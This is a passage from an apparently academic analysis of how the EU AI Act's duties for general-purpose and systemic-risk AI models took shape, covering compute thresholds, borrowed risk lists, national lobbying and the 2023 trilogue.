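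The brief against an exemption also continued earlier work, since Mozilla had published on the subject before ChatGPT. Gebru condemned the pause letter in March and two weeks later signed the brief, which opposed the same opt-out as the institute did. The brief's authors and the institute agreed on who should bear the duties but disagreed about which dangers mattered most, so they were not a coalition in Sabatier's sense.

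Corporate Europe Observatory names Cédric O, a co-founding adviser to Mistral, as one of the three initiators of the executives' letter. O was France's secretary of state for digital affairs until May 2022, the month the French Council presidency first proposed duties for developers of general-purpose AI. A year later, he was campaigning against the Parliament's version of such duties. A change of interests seems to explain this better than a stable set of beliefs, although he could consistently have supported the milder French text and opposed Article 28b.

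### Did the letters turn the debate towards safety?

Critics of the pause letter feared it would distract lawmakers from harm AI was already doing. DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* asked regulators to focus on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour practices. Margaret Mitchell, who co-wrote the statement, told Reuters that "ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have" (*AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*). Corporate Europe Observatory thought the focus on existential risk suited large technology companies because it gave them access to senior politicians and let them make voluntary promises about the distant future.

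Deepak P. (2024), in *AI Safety*, argues that the new enthusiasm for safety had already influenced the AI Act. He writes that "safety" mostly meant the safety of people in the 2021 draft, but that by December 2023 the wording had "changed considerably" and AI itself had to be safe. His evidence for the later wording, however, is a press release from the Parliament. The first objective in the Commission's 2021 proposal was also that AI systems on the EU market should be safe and respect fundamental rights law, so the language he treats as new was there from the start.

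The drafts of the Act show little sign that the change in the debate displaced present harms. Article 28b named risks to health, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy, and did not mention extinction. In November 2023, the Council presidency was still telling governments that a deal required some form of fundamental rights impact assessment. Deepak P.'s argument is stronger for events outside the Act. That month, the British government held a summit on AI safety, and Britain and the United States announced safety institutes.

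Comparing drafts cannot settle the whole dispute, though, because it cannot show which protections negotiators might have added if they had spent less time on foundation models. Concern about the most powerful AI could also weaken a law by narrowing it. Microsoft argued in a paper it sent to governments on 13 October 2023 that the Act should focus "only on the most capable category of models", which would have freed every other model from these duties. The negotiators instead reserved the heaviest duties for the most capable models and kept rules on documentation and copyright for the rest.

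## The systemic-risk rules and the compute threshold

The final Act gives developers of the most capable general-purpose models extra duties because of "systemic risk". A model falls into this tier mainly because of the amount of computation used to train it. Neither the Council's general approach nor the Parliament's Article 28b contained such a tier. The negotiators wrote most of the rules for it in seven weeks, and four texts record the work: a Council presidency note of 17 October 2023, another of 28 November, a compromise of 6 December and the final Act.

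Three international texts appeared between the two notes. On 30 October, the G7, a group of large democracies, issued a voluntary code for AI developers (European Commission, *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Advanced AI Systems*, 2023). Biden signed a US executive order on AI the same day. On 1 and 2 November, Britain hosted an AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, where participants agreed a declaration. Anything in the October note was therefore written before all three texts appeared.

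### "Very capable" models in October

In October, the Council of the European Union suggested requiring the developers of all foundation models to document their training process, evaluate their models with standard tests and give information to companies building on them. Developers of "very capable" foundation models would have heavier duties. They would also have to run a system for assessing and reducing risks, and outside testers vetted by a new AI Office would regularly try to make their models misbehave. Independent auditors would check whether these developers met their transparency duties.

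The presidency wanted similar testing and risk management for general-purpose systems with a very large number of users. It suggested a cut-off of 10,000 registered business users or 45 million registered end users.

"Very capable" meant that a model's abilities went beyond the state of the art and that researchers might not yet fully understand them. Nobody could reliably measure this, so the presidency proposed using training compute as a stand-in. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic steps, called floating-point operations (FLOPs), used to train a model. The presidency gave no figure for the threshold, but wanted it to match the best models expected in 2024 or 2025. A developer whose model crossed the threshold would have to notify the AI Office, and could then argue that the model was not very capable. The office could also classify a model below the threshold as very capable,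 for example after a warning from scientists.

Much of this design came from existing EU law. The Digital Markets Act already used the figures of 10,000 business users and 45 million end users to identify the largest platforms. The presidency modelled its vetted testers on the "trusted flaggers" who report illegal content under the Digital Services Act. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* traces the two levels of duties to the Digital Services Act and the developer's right to contest its classification to the Digital Markets Act.

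The October note also used the term "systemic risk" and gave two examples: danger to life or public health on a large scale, and harm to democracy through mass disinformation. It did not mention weapons, cyberattacks or models that copy themselves. The presidency knew about Britain's plans, since it suggested that the AI Office could support "the UK proposal for an international AI safety testing framework". But the top tier, the use of compute and the duty to manage systemic risks were in place before the governments met at Bletchley.

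### From 10²⁶ to 10²⁵

Six weeks later, the Council of the European Union turned the plan into draft articles, which replaced "foundation model" with "general-purpose AI model" and "very capable" with "systemic risk". A model would automatically enter the top tier if it met either of two thresholds. The draft presumed that a model had "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁶ floating-point operations (FLOPs). It presumed a significant effect on the EU market if the model had at least 10,000 registered business users there.

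The duties had become lighter. The draft no longer included vetted testers or independent auditors, and the presidency told governments that it contained "only very limited obligations". Developers in the top tier would have to assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, secure the model against intruders and help the Commission prepare codes of practice. France, Germany and Italy still did not support the presidency's approach, according to Agence Europe's *Spanish Presidency of EU Council fine-tunes its compromise on foundation models*.

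The 6 December text, *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems*, lowered the threshold to 10²⁵ and removed the user test from the main rule. Having 10,000 business users would no longer put a model in the top tier automatically. It became one of several criteria in an annex for the Commission to consider when deciding whether to add a model. The change seems hasty, because the article on notifying the Commission still referred to the deleted test.

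The compromise also limited mandatory model evaluation, previously required of every developer, to developers in the top tier. It newly required those developers to carry out adversarial testing, which means deliberately trying to make a model fail or misbehave, and to report on energy consumption.

| | 17 October | 28 November | 6 December | Final Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | No figure; aimed at the best models of 2024/25 | 10²⁶ | 10²⁵ | 10²⁵ |
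| Number of users | Separate duties for widely used systems | Automatic entry at 10,000 business users | One criterion for a Commission decision | One criterion for a Commission decision |
| Model evaluation | All models | All models | Top tier | Top tier |
| Adversarial testing | By vetted outsiders, for the top tier and widely used systems | No duty to test, only to document any tests | Top tier; outsiders not required | Top tier; outsiders not required |
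| Energy use | Nothing | Possible topic for codes of practice | Reporting duty for the top tier | Item in technical documentation |
| Changes to the threshold | By implementing act | By implementing act | By delegated act | By delegated act |

The last row reflects a dispute over power. Governments have more control over implementing acts than over delegated acts, and in November the presidency said it intended to insist on implementing acts. The December text instead gave the Commission the power to adopt delegated acts, which either the Parliament or the Council can block.

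### The final duties

The final Act keeps the two levels. Article 53 requires the developers of general-purpose models to write technical documentation, inform companies building on the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. The first two duties do not apply to many open-source models outside the top tier. Article 55 adds four duties for models with systemic risk:

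- evaluate the model, including through adversarial testing;
- assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level;
- track serious incidents and report them to the authorities, with possible remedies;
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against security threats.

Under Article 52, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the compute threshold or learning that it will. The developer may argue against the classification, as in the October plan. Article 54 requires developers outside the EU to appoint a representative inside it, and Article 56 covers the codes of practice that developers can use to show compliance.

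The text also changed in small but important ways after 6 December. The compromise had allowed the Commission to update the threshold, but Article 51, as reproduced by the data protection firm DATUREX, states that the Commission "shall" do so when necessary to reflect the state of the art. The definition of systemic risk became wider. In December, it required both a significant market effect from a model's reach and foreseeable harm to health, safety, fundamental rights or society. The final definition replaces "and" with "or", so a dangerous model with few users can qualify.

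Recital 111 of the EU AI Act calls 10²⁵ an "initial threshold". The training compute counted toward it includes pre-training, in which a model learns from a huge body of data, as well as fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data. Much like the November draft, the recital treats wide reach as a separate reason to classify a model as posing systemic risk. The articles no longer make that classification automatic, so a popular model below the threshold generally enters the top tier only if the Commission designates it using the criteria in Annex XIII.

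### What a tenfold cut means

A common rule of thumb for estimating training compute multiplies three numbers: the model's parameters (its adjustable internal values), the tokens (words or parts of words) in its training text, and six. The six covers the operations that each parameter needs for each token, about two to make a prediction and four to learn from the error. OpenAI trained GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, on about 300 billion tokens:

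6 × (1.75 × 10¹¹) × (3 × 10¹¹) ≈ 3 × 10²³ FLOPs

GPT-3's training compute was therefore about 1/30 of the December threshold and 1/300 of the November one. In the recruitment example, OpenAI would have had only the basic duties under either text.

Companies often keep the size of newer models secret. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* describes another way to estimate training compute, which is to multiply the speed of the computers by the time they spent on training. If a company has 10,000 chips that each perform 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, roughly the practical speed of a leading AI chip in 2020, together they perform 10¹⁸ operations per second. They would reach 10²⁵ operations in 10⁷ seconds, or about 116 days, but would need more than three years to reach 10²⁶.

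In *Statement on the AI Act Trilogue Results*, the legal scholar Hacker (2023) listed the models he believed each threshold would cover. He did not discuss a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, but outside estimates put GPT-4's training compute at about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, well below that level.

| Threshold | Models of 2023 above it |
|---|---|
| 10²⁶ | Probably none |
| 10²⁵ | GPT-4, possibly Gemini and one or two others |
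| 10²⁴ | Also GPT-3.5, Claude and Bard |

With the cut, the top tier included the leading model on sale rather than only future models. The long-term effect was smaller. The compute used to train the largest models was growing roughly fourfold a year, and at that rate it grows tenfold in about 20 months. The duties for general-purpose models did not apply until August 2025, so some new models would probably have crossed even the higher threshold soon afterwards.

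Hacker thought 10²⁵ was still too high, because models trained with 10²⁴ FLOPs already presented safety and cybersecurity risks. He cited an estimate that compliance would add only about 1% to the development costs of such models. He also called the basic duties "extremely toothless" and wanted adversarial testing for all foundation models. His argument is strongest on the December trade-off, because once evaluation applied only to the top tier, the threshold decided whether a developer had to test its model at all.

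Another objection is that compute is only a rough measure of danger. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* notes that small models trained on more and better data can outperform larger ones, so any fixed threshold will become less useful over time. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, adds that companies also improve models in other ways, such as letting them reason for longer before they answer. That computation takes place after training, so it is unclear whether it counts toward the threshold. The Commission can respond by changing the threshold or designating a model directly. But Caputo expects the threshold to matter more than the word "presumption" suggests, because it gives a regulator with few staff a clear place to start.

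Compute may also help determine which models have any duties under these rules. Caputo found it unclear whether even GPT-3 counts as a general-purpose model. The December compromise suggested that a model with at least a billion parameters could qualify. Pinsent Masons' *EU moves to clarify AI Act scope for gen-AI* reports that the AI Office later considered using compute thresholds to decide which models count.

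### Who proposed the numbers?

The idea of a compute threshold came from researchers. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* credits a research centre on AI governance with proposing compute as a way to regulate capable models. It also quotes a July 2023 paper that suggested a simple rule for spotting dangerous capabilities, "for example 10^26 FLOP". Jess Whittlestone co-wrote both that paper and the 2021 submission to the Commission that mentioned recording training compute.

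The US order used the same number. It required companies to report to the government on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, until officials set more precise conditions (Federal Register, 2023). The EU's November draft had the same threshold, but that alone is modest evidence of borrowing, since both could have taken it from the July paper.

The definition of a floating-point operation is much better evidence of borrowing. The November draft's 35-word definition matches the one in the US order exactly, down to "an integer of fixed precision scaled by an integer exponent". Two teams are unlikely to have written that independently, so unless both copied an earlier text, the EU's drafters took it from the order within a month. The definition is still in the final Act. The December compromise contains a smaller sign of borrowing. The US order set a lower threshold, 10²³, for models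 trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, and the compromise added "biological sequences" to the criteria for Commission decisions, though the EU did not adopt a lower threshold for such models.

It is less clear where the 10²⁵ threshold came from. According to *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, negotiators debated thresholds from 10²¹ to 10²⁶ before settling on it. Recital 111 explains why the Act uses compute but gives no reason for this number. The Commission is the most likely author of the figure, because the December text is marked as a revision of a "Commission compromise proposal v2". But the Commission may have been writing down a bargain between Parliament and the Council, so it is unclear who asked for the change.

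The threshold may have been cut as part of a bargain, which would fit the rest of the text. The Parliament wanted binding duties for all foundation models and would have gained little from a top tier that contained no models at the start. In December, it lost mandatory evaluation for ordinary models, but the top tier grew and gained duties on testing and energy. The definition of systemic risk also came to include fundamental rights, and the Commission got the delegated acts that the presidency had resisted. This evidence is circumstantial, but the international texts cannot explain the cut by themselves, because they were already public when the presidency proposed 10²⁶.

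### Where the list of risks came from

The December compromise added a recital with a long list of systemic risks, which became the EU AI Act's *Recital 110* almost unchanged. The recital attributes much of the list to "international approaches" without naming any. The most likely sources are the G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* and the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). The US order covers many of the same dangers in different words.

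| Risk | Recital 110 | G7 code | Bletchley Declaration | US order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons | "weapons development, design acquisition, or use" | Same words | Mentions biotechnology | Help for "non-experts" in making or using weapons |
| Cyberattack | "vulnerability discovery, exploitation, or operational use" | Same words | Mentions cybersecurity | "automated vulnerability discovery and exploitation" |
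| Physical systems | "control physical systems and interfere with critical infrastructure" | Same words | No match | Tests of tools that "influence real or virtual events" |
| Self-replication | "making copies of themselves or 'self-replicating' or training other models" | Same words | No match | "self-replication or propagation" |
| Loss of control | "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" | No match | Same words | "evasion of human control or oversight" |
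| Chain reaction | "could affect up to an entire city" | Same words | No match | No match |

The EU recital even repeats a punctuation error from the G7 code. The G7 list adapts commitments that AI companies had made to the US government in July 2023, published in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). The American text refers to weapons "development, design, acquisition, or use", but the G7 code and the EU recital both omit the comma after "design". The EU drafters also shortened the passage on cyberattacks and left a broken phrase, "the ways in vulnerability discovery", which is still in the law. These errors are about the strongest evidence of copying that a comparison of texts can provide.

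The November draft's definition of high-impact capabilities also resembles the Bletchley Declaration's description of frontier AI. Both refer, in nearly the same words, to models that "match or exceed" the capabilities of the most advanced models. Under the October plan, a very capable model had to go beyond the state of the art. On a strict reading, that might have excluded the best existing model, which the November definition would include.

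The list could affect what developers have to do, even though it is only in a recital. Article 55 requires developers to assess systemic risks, and the recital names some that they might otherwise dismiss as speculation. ACS's *G7 warns of AI self-replication risk* described the G7 wording as tacit support for the controversial view that AI might threaten humanity's existence. The recital brought that wording into European law, alongside bias, disinformation and threats to privacy. But earlier drafts already required developers to manage systemic risks, so the borrowed list only made an existing duty more specific.

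### Focusing events or an expert network?

The summit and the other two texts do not fit Birkland's definition of a focusing event. They were not sudden, because governments had prepared them for months, and officials knew about them long before the public did. They described possible harms that researchers and companies had already discussed, rather than harms just revealed by an accident or attack.

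A better explanation for the copying is that officials and researchers working on the same technical problem in different institutions form an expert network and reuse each other's texts. The White House promised in July to work with allies on an international code of conduct. G7 leaders (2023) said their code built on earlier work by ministers, including a statement of 7 September. Habuka and Socol de la Osa, in *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process*, found that the code closely follows policies that G7 members already had. The EU takes part in the G7 and was represented at Bletchley, so its drafters were partly borrowing from texts that EU officials had helped to negotiate.

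Borrowing was also practical, because the drafters had little time and governments had already agreed to the wording. France, Germany and Italy opposed the presidency's approach to foundation models, but all three belong to the G7 and had endorsed the Bletchley Declaration. It would have been awkward for them to call the same list of risks unreasonable a month later.

Members of this network shared a vocabulary for the risks of advanced AI but disagreed about whether the rules should be binding, so they were not an advocacy coalition in Sabatier's sense. The G7 code was voluntary and the US order mainly required information, while the EU imposed legal duties. Kingdon's theory fits the episode fairly well if the trilogue itself was the policy window. Specialists had a threshold and a list of risks ready, and negotiators who needed a deal in December used them. The summit may have made the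 subject more urgent, but only a few phrases in the drafts depend on it.

The EU's version has outlasted the American rule it borrowed from, because President Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office in January 2025. A 2026 US order instead directs officials to identify frontier models through classified tests of their cyber capabilities, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

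## The French, German and Italian objection of November 2023

On 18 November 2023, less than three weeks before the final trilogue, France, Germany and Italy asked the other EU governments not to write binding duties for foundation models into the AI Act. They cited no accident or scandal. Companies with an obvious interest in the rules had been lobbying Paris and Berlin for months. The objection is therefore the best evidence for the view that organised interests, more than events, decided what the Act requires of general-purpose AI.

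### The breakdown of 10 November

Spain, which held the Council presidency, wanted heavier duties for the most capable models than for the rest. DLA Piper's *EU AI Act update* (2023) reports that negotiators seemed close to agreeing on this tiered approach when the fourth trilogue ended on 24 October. The agreement began to break down on 9 November. At a meeting of the Council's telecommunications working party that day, some governments opposed any regulation of foundation models, according to Taylor Wessing's *AI Act at risk* (2023).

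Negotiators from the Council and the Parliament met the next day to work on those rules. Table.Media reported that the Parliament's team walked out together because the presidency had no clear mandate. Kai Zenner, Voss's adviser, told IAPP that he would have put the Act's chances that day at 10% at most. By the following Wednesday he thought they were about even.

The two sides scheduled another technical meeting for 14 November, according to Agence Europe's *AI Act, co-legislators attempt to reach agreement on foundation models*. A day later, Benifei said foundation models could be left to a future AI body and to implementing acts, but called this "not the desired scenario", according to Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI*. This option would have been close to the Council's 2022 plan.

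The three governments circulated their joint paper the day after OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, but France and Germany had made their objection known before the dismissal.

France, Germany and Italy needed a fourth government to block the law, and they probably had one. The Council adopts such a law by qualified majority, which means at least 15 of the 27 governments, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. The three countries have about 47% of the population, well over the 35% needed to block a law, but a blocking minority must also include at least four governments, so the other 24 could have outvoted them if they had stood alone. Several other governments had opposed the tiered approach, however, and Table.Media expected that the presidency would not find a qualified majority.

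### What the three governments asked for

Italy, France and Germany's *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023) is a "non-paper", an informal document that lets governments propose a position without formally committing to it. The three governments argued that the risks of AI lie in its applications, so the Act should not regulate "the technology as such". The law could regulate general-purpose systems, but the models underneath them should fall under "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". Meyer (2023) explains in *Europe's quest to lead in AI regulation is in serious doubt* that the law would then cover ChatGPT but not GPT-4.

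Under the governments' proposal for "mandatory self-regulation", developers would have to publish model cards describing their models. The governments suggested that a card could include the number of parameters, the intended use, known limitations, and the results of bias studies and red-teaming (adversarial testing). A governance body could write guidelines and check the cards. Companies could report a developer that broke the code, and the governments said the authority should make suspected violations public.

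Developers would face no penalties at first. The EU could create a sanctions system later, but only after an observation period and an impact assessment, and only if developers had repeatedly broken the transparency rules without correcting the problem. In the recruitment example, OpenAI would have had to publish what it knew about bias in GPT-3 but would have had no legal duty to reduce that bias.

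Agence Europe called the joint paper a U-turn. That description fits France, whose Council presidency had proposed duties in May 2022 that also covered pre-trained models. It fits the Council as a whole less well, because the general approach of December 2022 dealt mainly with general-purpose systems that might be put to high-risk uses, and the joint paper still accepted rules for systems. The three governments were partly defending the Council's original position against the Parliament's newer idea of regulating models, so some of their objection dates from before ChatGPT.

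### From the joint paper to the deal

The Parliament's negotiators rejected the paper at once, and Voss wrote that the Parliament could not accept it. According to Meyer, Voss argued that even minimal self-regulation would have to cover transparency, cybersecurity and information for other companies, "which is exactly what we ask for in the AI Act". The Spanish presidency thanked the three governments for their contribution and kept looking for a deal.

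The Commission then drafted a compromise that still required the makers of powerful general-purpose models to document them and accept official monitoring. Meyer called it "weak sauce" compared with the Parliament's text. On 28 November, the Council of the European Union sent the ambassadors a version that took account of the "most recent feedback from the delegations". That wording is the closest thing to a written admission that the objection changed the draft. The new version dropped the October plan's vetted outside testers and independent auditors, and added codes of practice.

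A more specific clue is a footnote to the duty to write technical documentation. It contains an instruction to add a recital "referring to the possibility to use model cards", and it came ten days after the three governments had asked for model cards. The annex on documentation also covers four of the five items they had suggested, all except the results of studies on bias. But the match is weaker evidence than it looks, because researchers including Margaret Mitchell and Timnit Gebru had proposed model cards in 2018, many developers already published them, and the October plan had also required documentation. The annex also goes much further than a typical card, requiring developers to document the origin of the training data and the computing power used.

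The codes of practice are harder to trace to the joint paper. Google's *Considerations regarding a tiered approach for foundation models and general purpose AI* (2023), written in October, had already recommended a code of practice for the most advanced models. The three governments may have created the demand for codes, but the drafters took the wording from an existing EU law, the Digital Services Act. The draft article on codes closely follows one in that act, with the same references to key performance indicators and the "needs and interests of all interested parties".

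One phrase in the November draft came close to what the three governments wanted. The draft let a developer that did not join an approved code prove compliance by other means, "including adherence to relevant self- or co-regulatory instruments". The final Act omits that phrase, and under Article 53 the Commission assesses whatever alternative the developer offers.

The final trilogue began on 6 December and ran for 22 hours before the negotiators paused. By early Thursday they had provisional terms on general-purpose AI, the issue that had nearly ended the talks in November. The terms included a Commission list of models with systemic risk and published summaries of training content, according to IAPP (2023). The negotiators still disagreed about policing and national security, and did not settle those issues until late on Friday. In the week before the deal, the rules for the top tier of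 models had also become stricter because the compute threshold fell tenfold, even though the three governments had opposed having a top tier at all.

### What became of the demands

| Demand in the joint paper | Fate | What the final Act does |
|---|---|---|
| No untested legal rules for models | Refused | Articles 53 and 55 put binding duties on their developers |
| No two-tier approach | Refused | Models with systemic risk have extra duties |
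| Self-regulation through codes of conduct | Softened | Codes of practice are one way to prove compliance with the duties |
| A distinction between models and systems | Entered | The Act defines both, but puts most of the duties on models |
| A model card for every model | Softened | Developers must write longer technical documentation, though many open-source models are exempt |
| A body to write guidelines and check compliance | Entered | The AI Office does this, with stronger powers |
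| A way to report breaches, with suspected ones made public | Softened | Companies building on a model may complain to the AI Office |
| No sanctions at first | Softened | Fines became possible a year after the duties began to apply |
| An impact assessment before any sanctions | Refused | The Act itself provides for fines |
| Use of the G7's principles | Softened | A recital borrows the G7's list of risks |
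| A role for European standards | Entered | Developers may eventually rely on a standard instead of a code |

The demands that entered the law were mostly uncontroversial. The Parliament had already proposed an AI Office, the October plan already treated models and systems separately, and standards had been part of the Act since 2021. The two most important demands, to have no binding rules and no tiers, failed.

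It is harder to judge whether the joint paper influenced the rule on fines. Article 101 lets the Commission fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Under Article 113, that power began in August 2026, a year after the duties began to apply in August 2025. The delay resembles the observation period in the joint paper, but the Act also phases in many other rules, and its fines do not depend on repeated breaches.

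The biggest concession in the drafts, the loss of outside testers and auditors, matches the companies' papers better than the governments' joint paper, which did not say who should do the testing. Google had called compulsory red-teaming by outsiders disproportionate, citing trade secrets and a shortage of qualified testers. Corporate Europe Observatory published a Microsoft paper that asked negotiators to remove "references to independent experts". It also reports that the US government had suggested in August that such experts need only be "sufficiently" independent.

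Google argued unsuccessfully against the compute threshold. It said that two models trained with the same amount of computation can differ greatly in safety, because one developer may have checked its data and tested the model while the other did neither. Google preferred to classify models by their benchmark results, which it compared to crash-testing cars instead of inspecting how they are made. But it conceded that such benchmarks were not yet well established, which was the presidency's reason for using compute.

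### The lobbying of 2023

Much of the evidence on lobbying comes from the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory. It counted 97 meetings on AI that senior Commission officials held from the start of 2023 to that autumn. Of these, 84 were with industry and trade associations, 12 with civil society and one with academics. The group also searched the Parliament's register for meetings whose titles mentioned AI and sorted the visitors by type. Members had registered 277 such meetings in the same period, 185 of them with industry.

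Corporate Europe Observatory's *Big Tech lobbying should not derail the AI Act* (2023) puts the share for the Commission at 86%, while Corporate Europe Observatory (2024) gives 78% for 2023 without explaining the difference. Both figures show that companies had far more access than their critics, but not what anyone said at the meetings or whether it changed an official's mind.

The companies' papers, several of which Corporate Europe Observatory obtained through requests to the Swedish government, are more informative. Meta sent governments a 134-page table in the same four-column format that the trilogue negotiators used, with "Meta's suggestion" where the draft agreement would have been. Microsoft's paper of 13 October recommended regulating only the most capable models, four days before the press reported that the presidency was planning a top tier. Corporate Europe Observatory concludes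 that Microsoft had inside knowledge of the talks. That is plausible but not certain, because in early September Google had already suggested limiting the rules to "the most capable foundation models".

Mistral AI, a French developer founded in spring 2023, had much better access to policymakers than its size would suggest. With 22 employees, it met the head of the Commission's digital department about two months after it was founded, and it opened a lobbying office that summer. Its representatives also dined with President Macron at the Elysée Palace. Its main lobbyist was Cédric O, Macron's former digital minister, who had said in 2022 that "we need more regulation". France's transparency authority had barred O from lobbying former government colleagues and from owning shares in technology companies. Corporate Europe Observatory cites reports that his Mistral shares earned him €23 million,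 but it does not establish that he broke the authority's terms. O and Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, also sat on the French government's advisory committee on generative AI.

Aleph Alpha, a German developer backed by SAP and Bosch, had twelve meetings with German ministers and state secretaries between June and November 2023, including at least one with Chancellor Olaf Scholz. Its founder, Jonas Andrulis, attended a cabinet retreat in August. In lobbying papers that LobbyControl obtained, the company argued that the law should regulate applications and not models. Volker Wissing, Germany's digital minister, later told Reuters almost the same thing, as quoted by The Decoder: "We need to regulate the applications and not the technology."

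These meetings, jobs and papers are documented, but Corporate Europe Observatory's claim that the two start-ups "tipped the scales" is an inference. The shared slogan is weak evidence for it, because Microsoft and OpenAI had used the same argument before Aleph Alpha did, and the Commission had built its 2021 proposal on regulating uses. The founder of Dust, another French AI company at the dinner, boasted that a week later the state had announced something based on his advice, but he did not identify the announcement in his post.

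The governments may also have influenced the companies. An internal memo from the German economy ministry in April 2023 recommended that the ministry become "visible" in AI because of the media coverage. Ministers who wanted a national success in AI had their own reasons to invite Andrulis. In October, French, German and Italian officials met technology companies to discuss industrial cooperation. Afterwards, Robert Habeck, Germany's economy minister, called for "innovation-friendly regulation".

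The further claim that Mistral did the "dirty work" of the large American companies rests on observers' impressions that those companies lobbied less towards the end of the negotiations, and on Microsoft's €15 million investment in Mistral in February 2024. Green members of the Parliament asked the Commission to examine whether Mistral had been a front for Microsoft. The investment came more than two months after the deal on the Act, and nobody has produced a document showing that the companies coordinated their lobbying.

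Corporate Europe Observatory does not quote a reply from either start-up to these allegations, but it does quote their views of the final Act. Mensch called it "perfectly manageable for us", and Andrulis said that "a lot of work led to significant improvements on the finish line". Andrulis's remark suggests that his company thought its efforts had succeeded, but his satisfaction is weak evidence that they influenced the Act.

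### Who wanted what before ChatGPT

If long-standing coalitions decided the outcome, the division between companies and their critics should predate ChatGPT. Tallberg, Lundgren and Geith (2023), in *AI Regulation in the European Union*, looked for it in the Commission's public consultation of 2020. Of 1,216 responses, they excluded those from private citizens, from organisations outside the EU and from respondents who gave no identity, leaving 505. The Commission had asked how important various concerns about AI were, such as danger to safety or discrimination, and how important it was to have mandatory rules on matters such as training data and human oversight. Respondents answered on a scale from 1 to 5. The table shows the estimated average for each group:

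| Group | Responses in the sample | Concern about AI | Importance of mandatory rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business | 201 | 3.92 | 4.18 |
| Academic | 85 | 4.39 | 4.54 |
| NGOs and consumer groups | 109 | 4.60 | 4.72 |
| Others, such as unions and public authorities | 110 | 4.57 | 4.76 |

More than two years before ChatGPT, businesses were already less worried than everyone else and wanted laxer rules. The gap was wider in countries with stronger commercial AI sectors, which fits a conflict in which France and Germany had national developers to protect. The coalition explanation could have been rejected without these results, but they aren't enough to confirm it.

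But the same figures show that even businesses thought mandatory rules were important. In their joint paper, France, Germany and Italy were therefore more opposed to binding duties for models than the average company had been to binding rules for AI in 2020. The two positions are not strictly comparable, because the consultation had no questions about foundation models and only about a quarter of the business respondents were technology companies. Tallberg and colleagues also measured what organisations wanted, not whether they got it.

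Businesses were also divided in 2023. Meyer reports that Europe's creative industries lobbied for regulating foundation models, largely because they wanted developers to disclose the sources of their training data.

### Why the binding duties survived

The coalition explanation has to account for why three governments representing nearly half the EU's population, backed by well-connected companies, did not get the binding duties removed. GZERO Media's *France puts the AI in laissez-faire* says that France tried "unsuccessfully" to water down the Act, while Corporate Europe Observatory calls the three governments' campaign "largely successful". These assessments differ because they use different baselines. The result was a defeat compared with what the governments sought in their joint paper, but a substantial victory compared with the Parliament's Article 28b, whose risk duties covered every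 foundation model.

Corporate Europe Observatory goes too far when it says that only transparency rules remained for most models, because their developers also need a policy for complying with copyright law. Its stronger point is that GPT-4 was the only model above the compute threshold at the time of the deal. The negotiators kept the heavy duties, but no European company had to meet them yet. If the French and German governments cared more about protecting Mistral and Aleph Alpha than about the principle of regulating applications, they could easily accept this result. The Parliament could accept it too, because the duties were in the law and covered the best-known model.

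Both sides also had a strong reason to settle. The European elections were due in June 2024, and IAPP warned that failure to agree in December could delay the Act by at least a year. France, Germany and Italy had begun their paper by endorsing a comprehensive AI law, so letting the Act collapse would have been awkward for them. This fits Sabatier's framework, in which negotiated agreement is one path to change.

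The three governments may also have conceded on foundation models in exchange for gains on other issues. Tudorache said in November that foundation models, policing and enforcement were "interlinked" and that negotiators had to solve them in parallel. France led the demand for a broad exemption for military and defence uses, and the Council got most of what it wanted on policing and national security. But no public document records such a trade, and the Council had wanted those exemptions anyway.

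The coalition explanation is weakest in assuming that beliefs are stable. France, like O, changed sides on duties for developers between 2022 and 2023, and Mistral was founded in between. National economic interest explains the change better than shared policy beliefs do. That interest partly depended on ChatGPT, since investors and ministers became much keener on European language models after its launch.

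ChatGPT also helped create the rules that the three governments opposed. The lobbying explains well why the Act lacks auditors and testers and places light duties on ordinary models, but it cannot explain why the Act regulates models at all.

France kept pressing after the deal, and in January 2025 it asked the Commission to update the systemic-risk threshold before the rules took effect that August (Bertuzzi and Comte, 2025, *EU threshold for AI models with 'systemic risk' needs reviewing, France urges*). Companies turned their lobbying to the code of practice that would spell out the duties. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl accused large American companies of weakening the code as well, according to Agence Europe's *Two NGOs denounce intensive lobbying by digital giants*.

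## Clearview AI, the Dutch benefits scandal and the rules on state use of AI

Before the Commission published its proposal in April 2021, the American company Clearview AI had collected billions of photographs of people without their consent, and the Dutch tax office had pushed thousands of innocent parents into debt. Unlike the launch of ChatGPT, both scandals involved harm to identifiable people. They also predate every draft of the Act, so there is no draft from before the scandals to compare with later ones. The drafts can still show what the Commission had written on the subject by April 2021 and how the Parliament and the national governments handled it afterwards.

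### How Clearview worked

Clearview's software copied photographs from social networks and other public web pages, along with the address of each page. It turned every face into a list of numbers describing its features. When a police officer uploaded a picture of a stranger, the software searched for faces with similar numbers and returned the matching photographs and links, which often led to a name. The *New York Times* exposed the company in January 2020.

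European data protection authorities could already apply the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which restricts the processing of biometric data such as face measurements. *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act* (Mantelero, 2024) cites decisions against Clearview by Italy's authority on 10 February 2022 and France's on 17 October 2022. Each authority fined the company €20 million and ordered it to delete the data of people in its country. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that several authorities imposed large fines on Clearview between 2022 and 2024.

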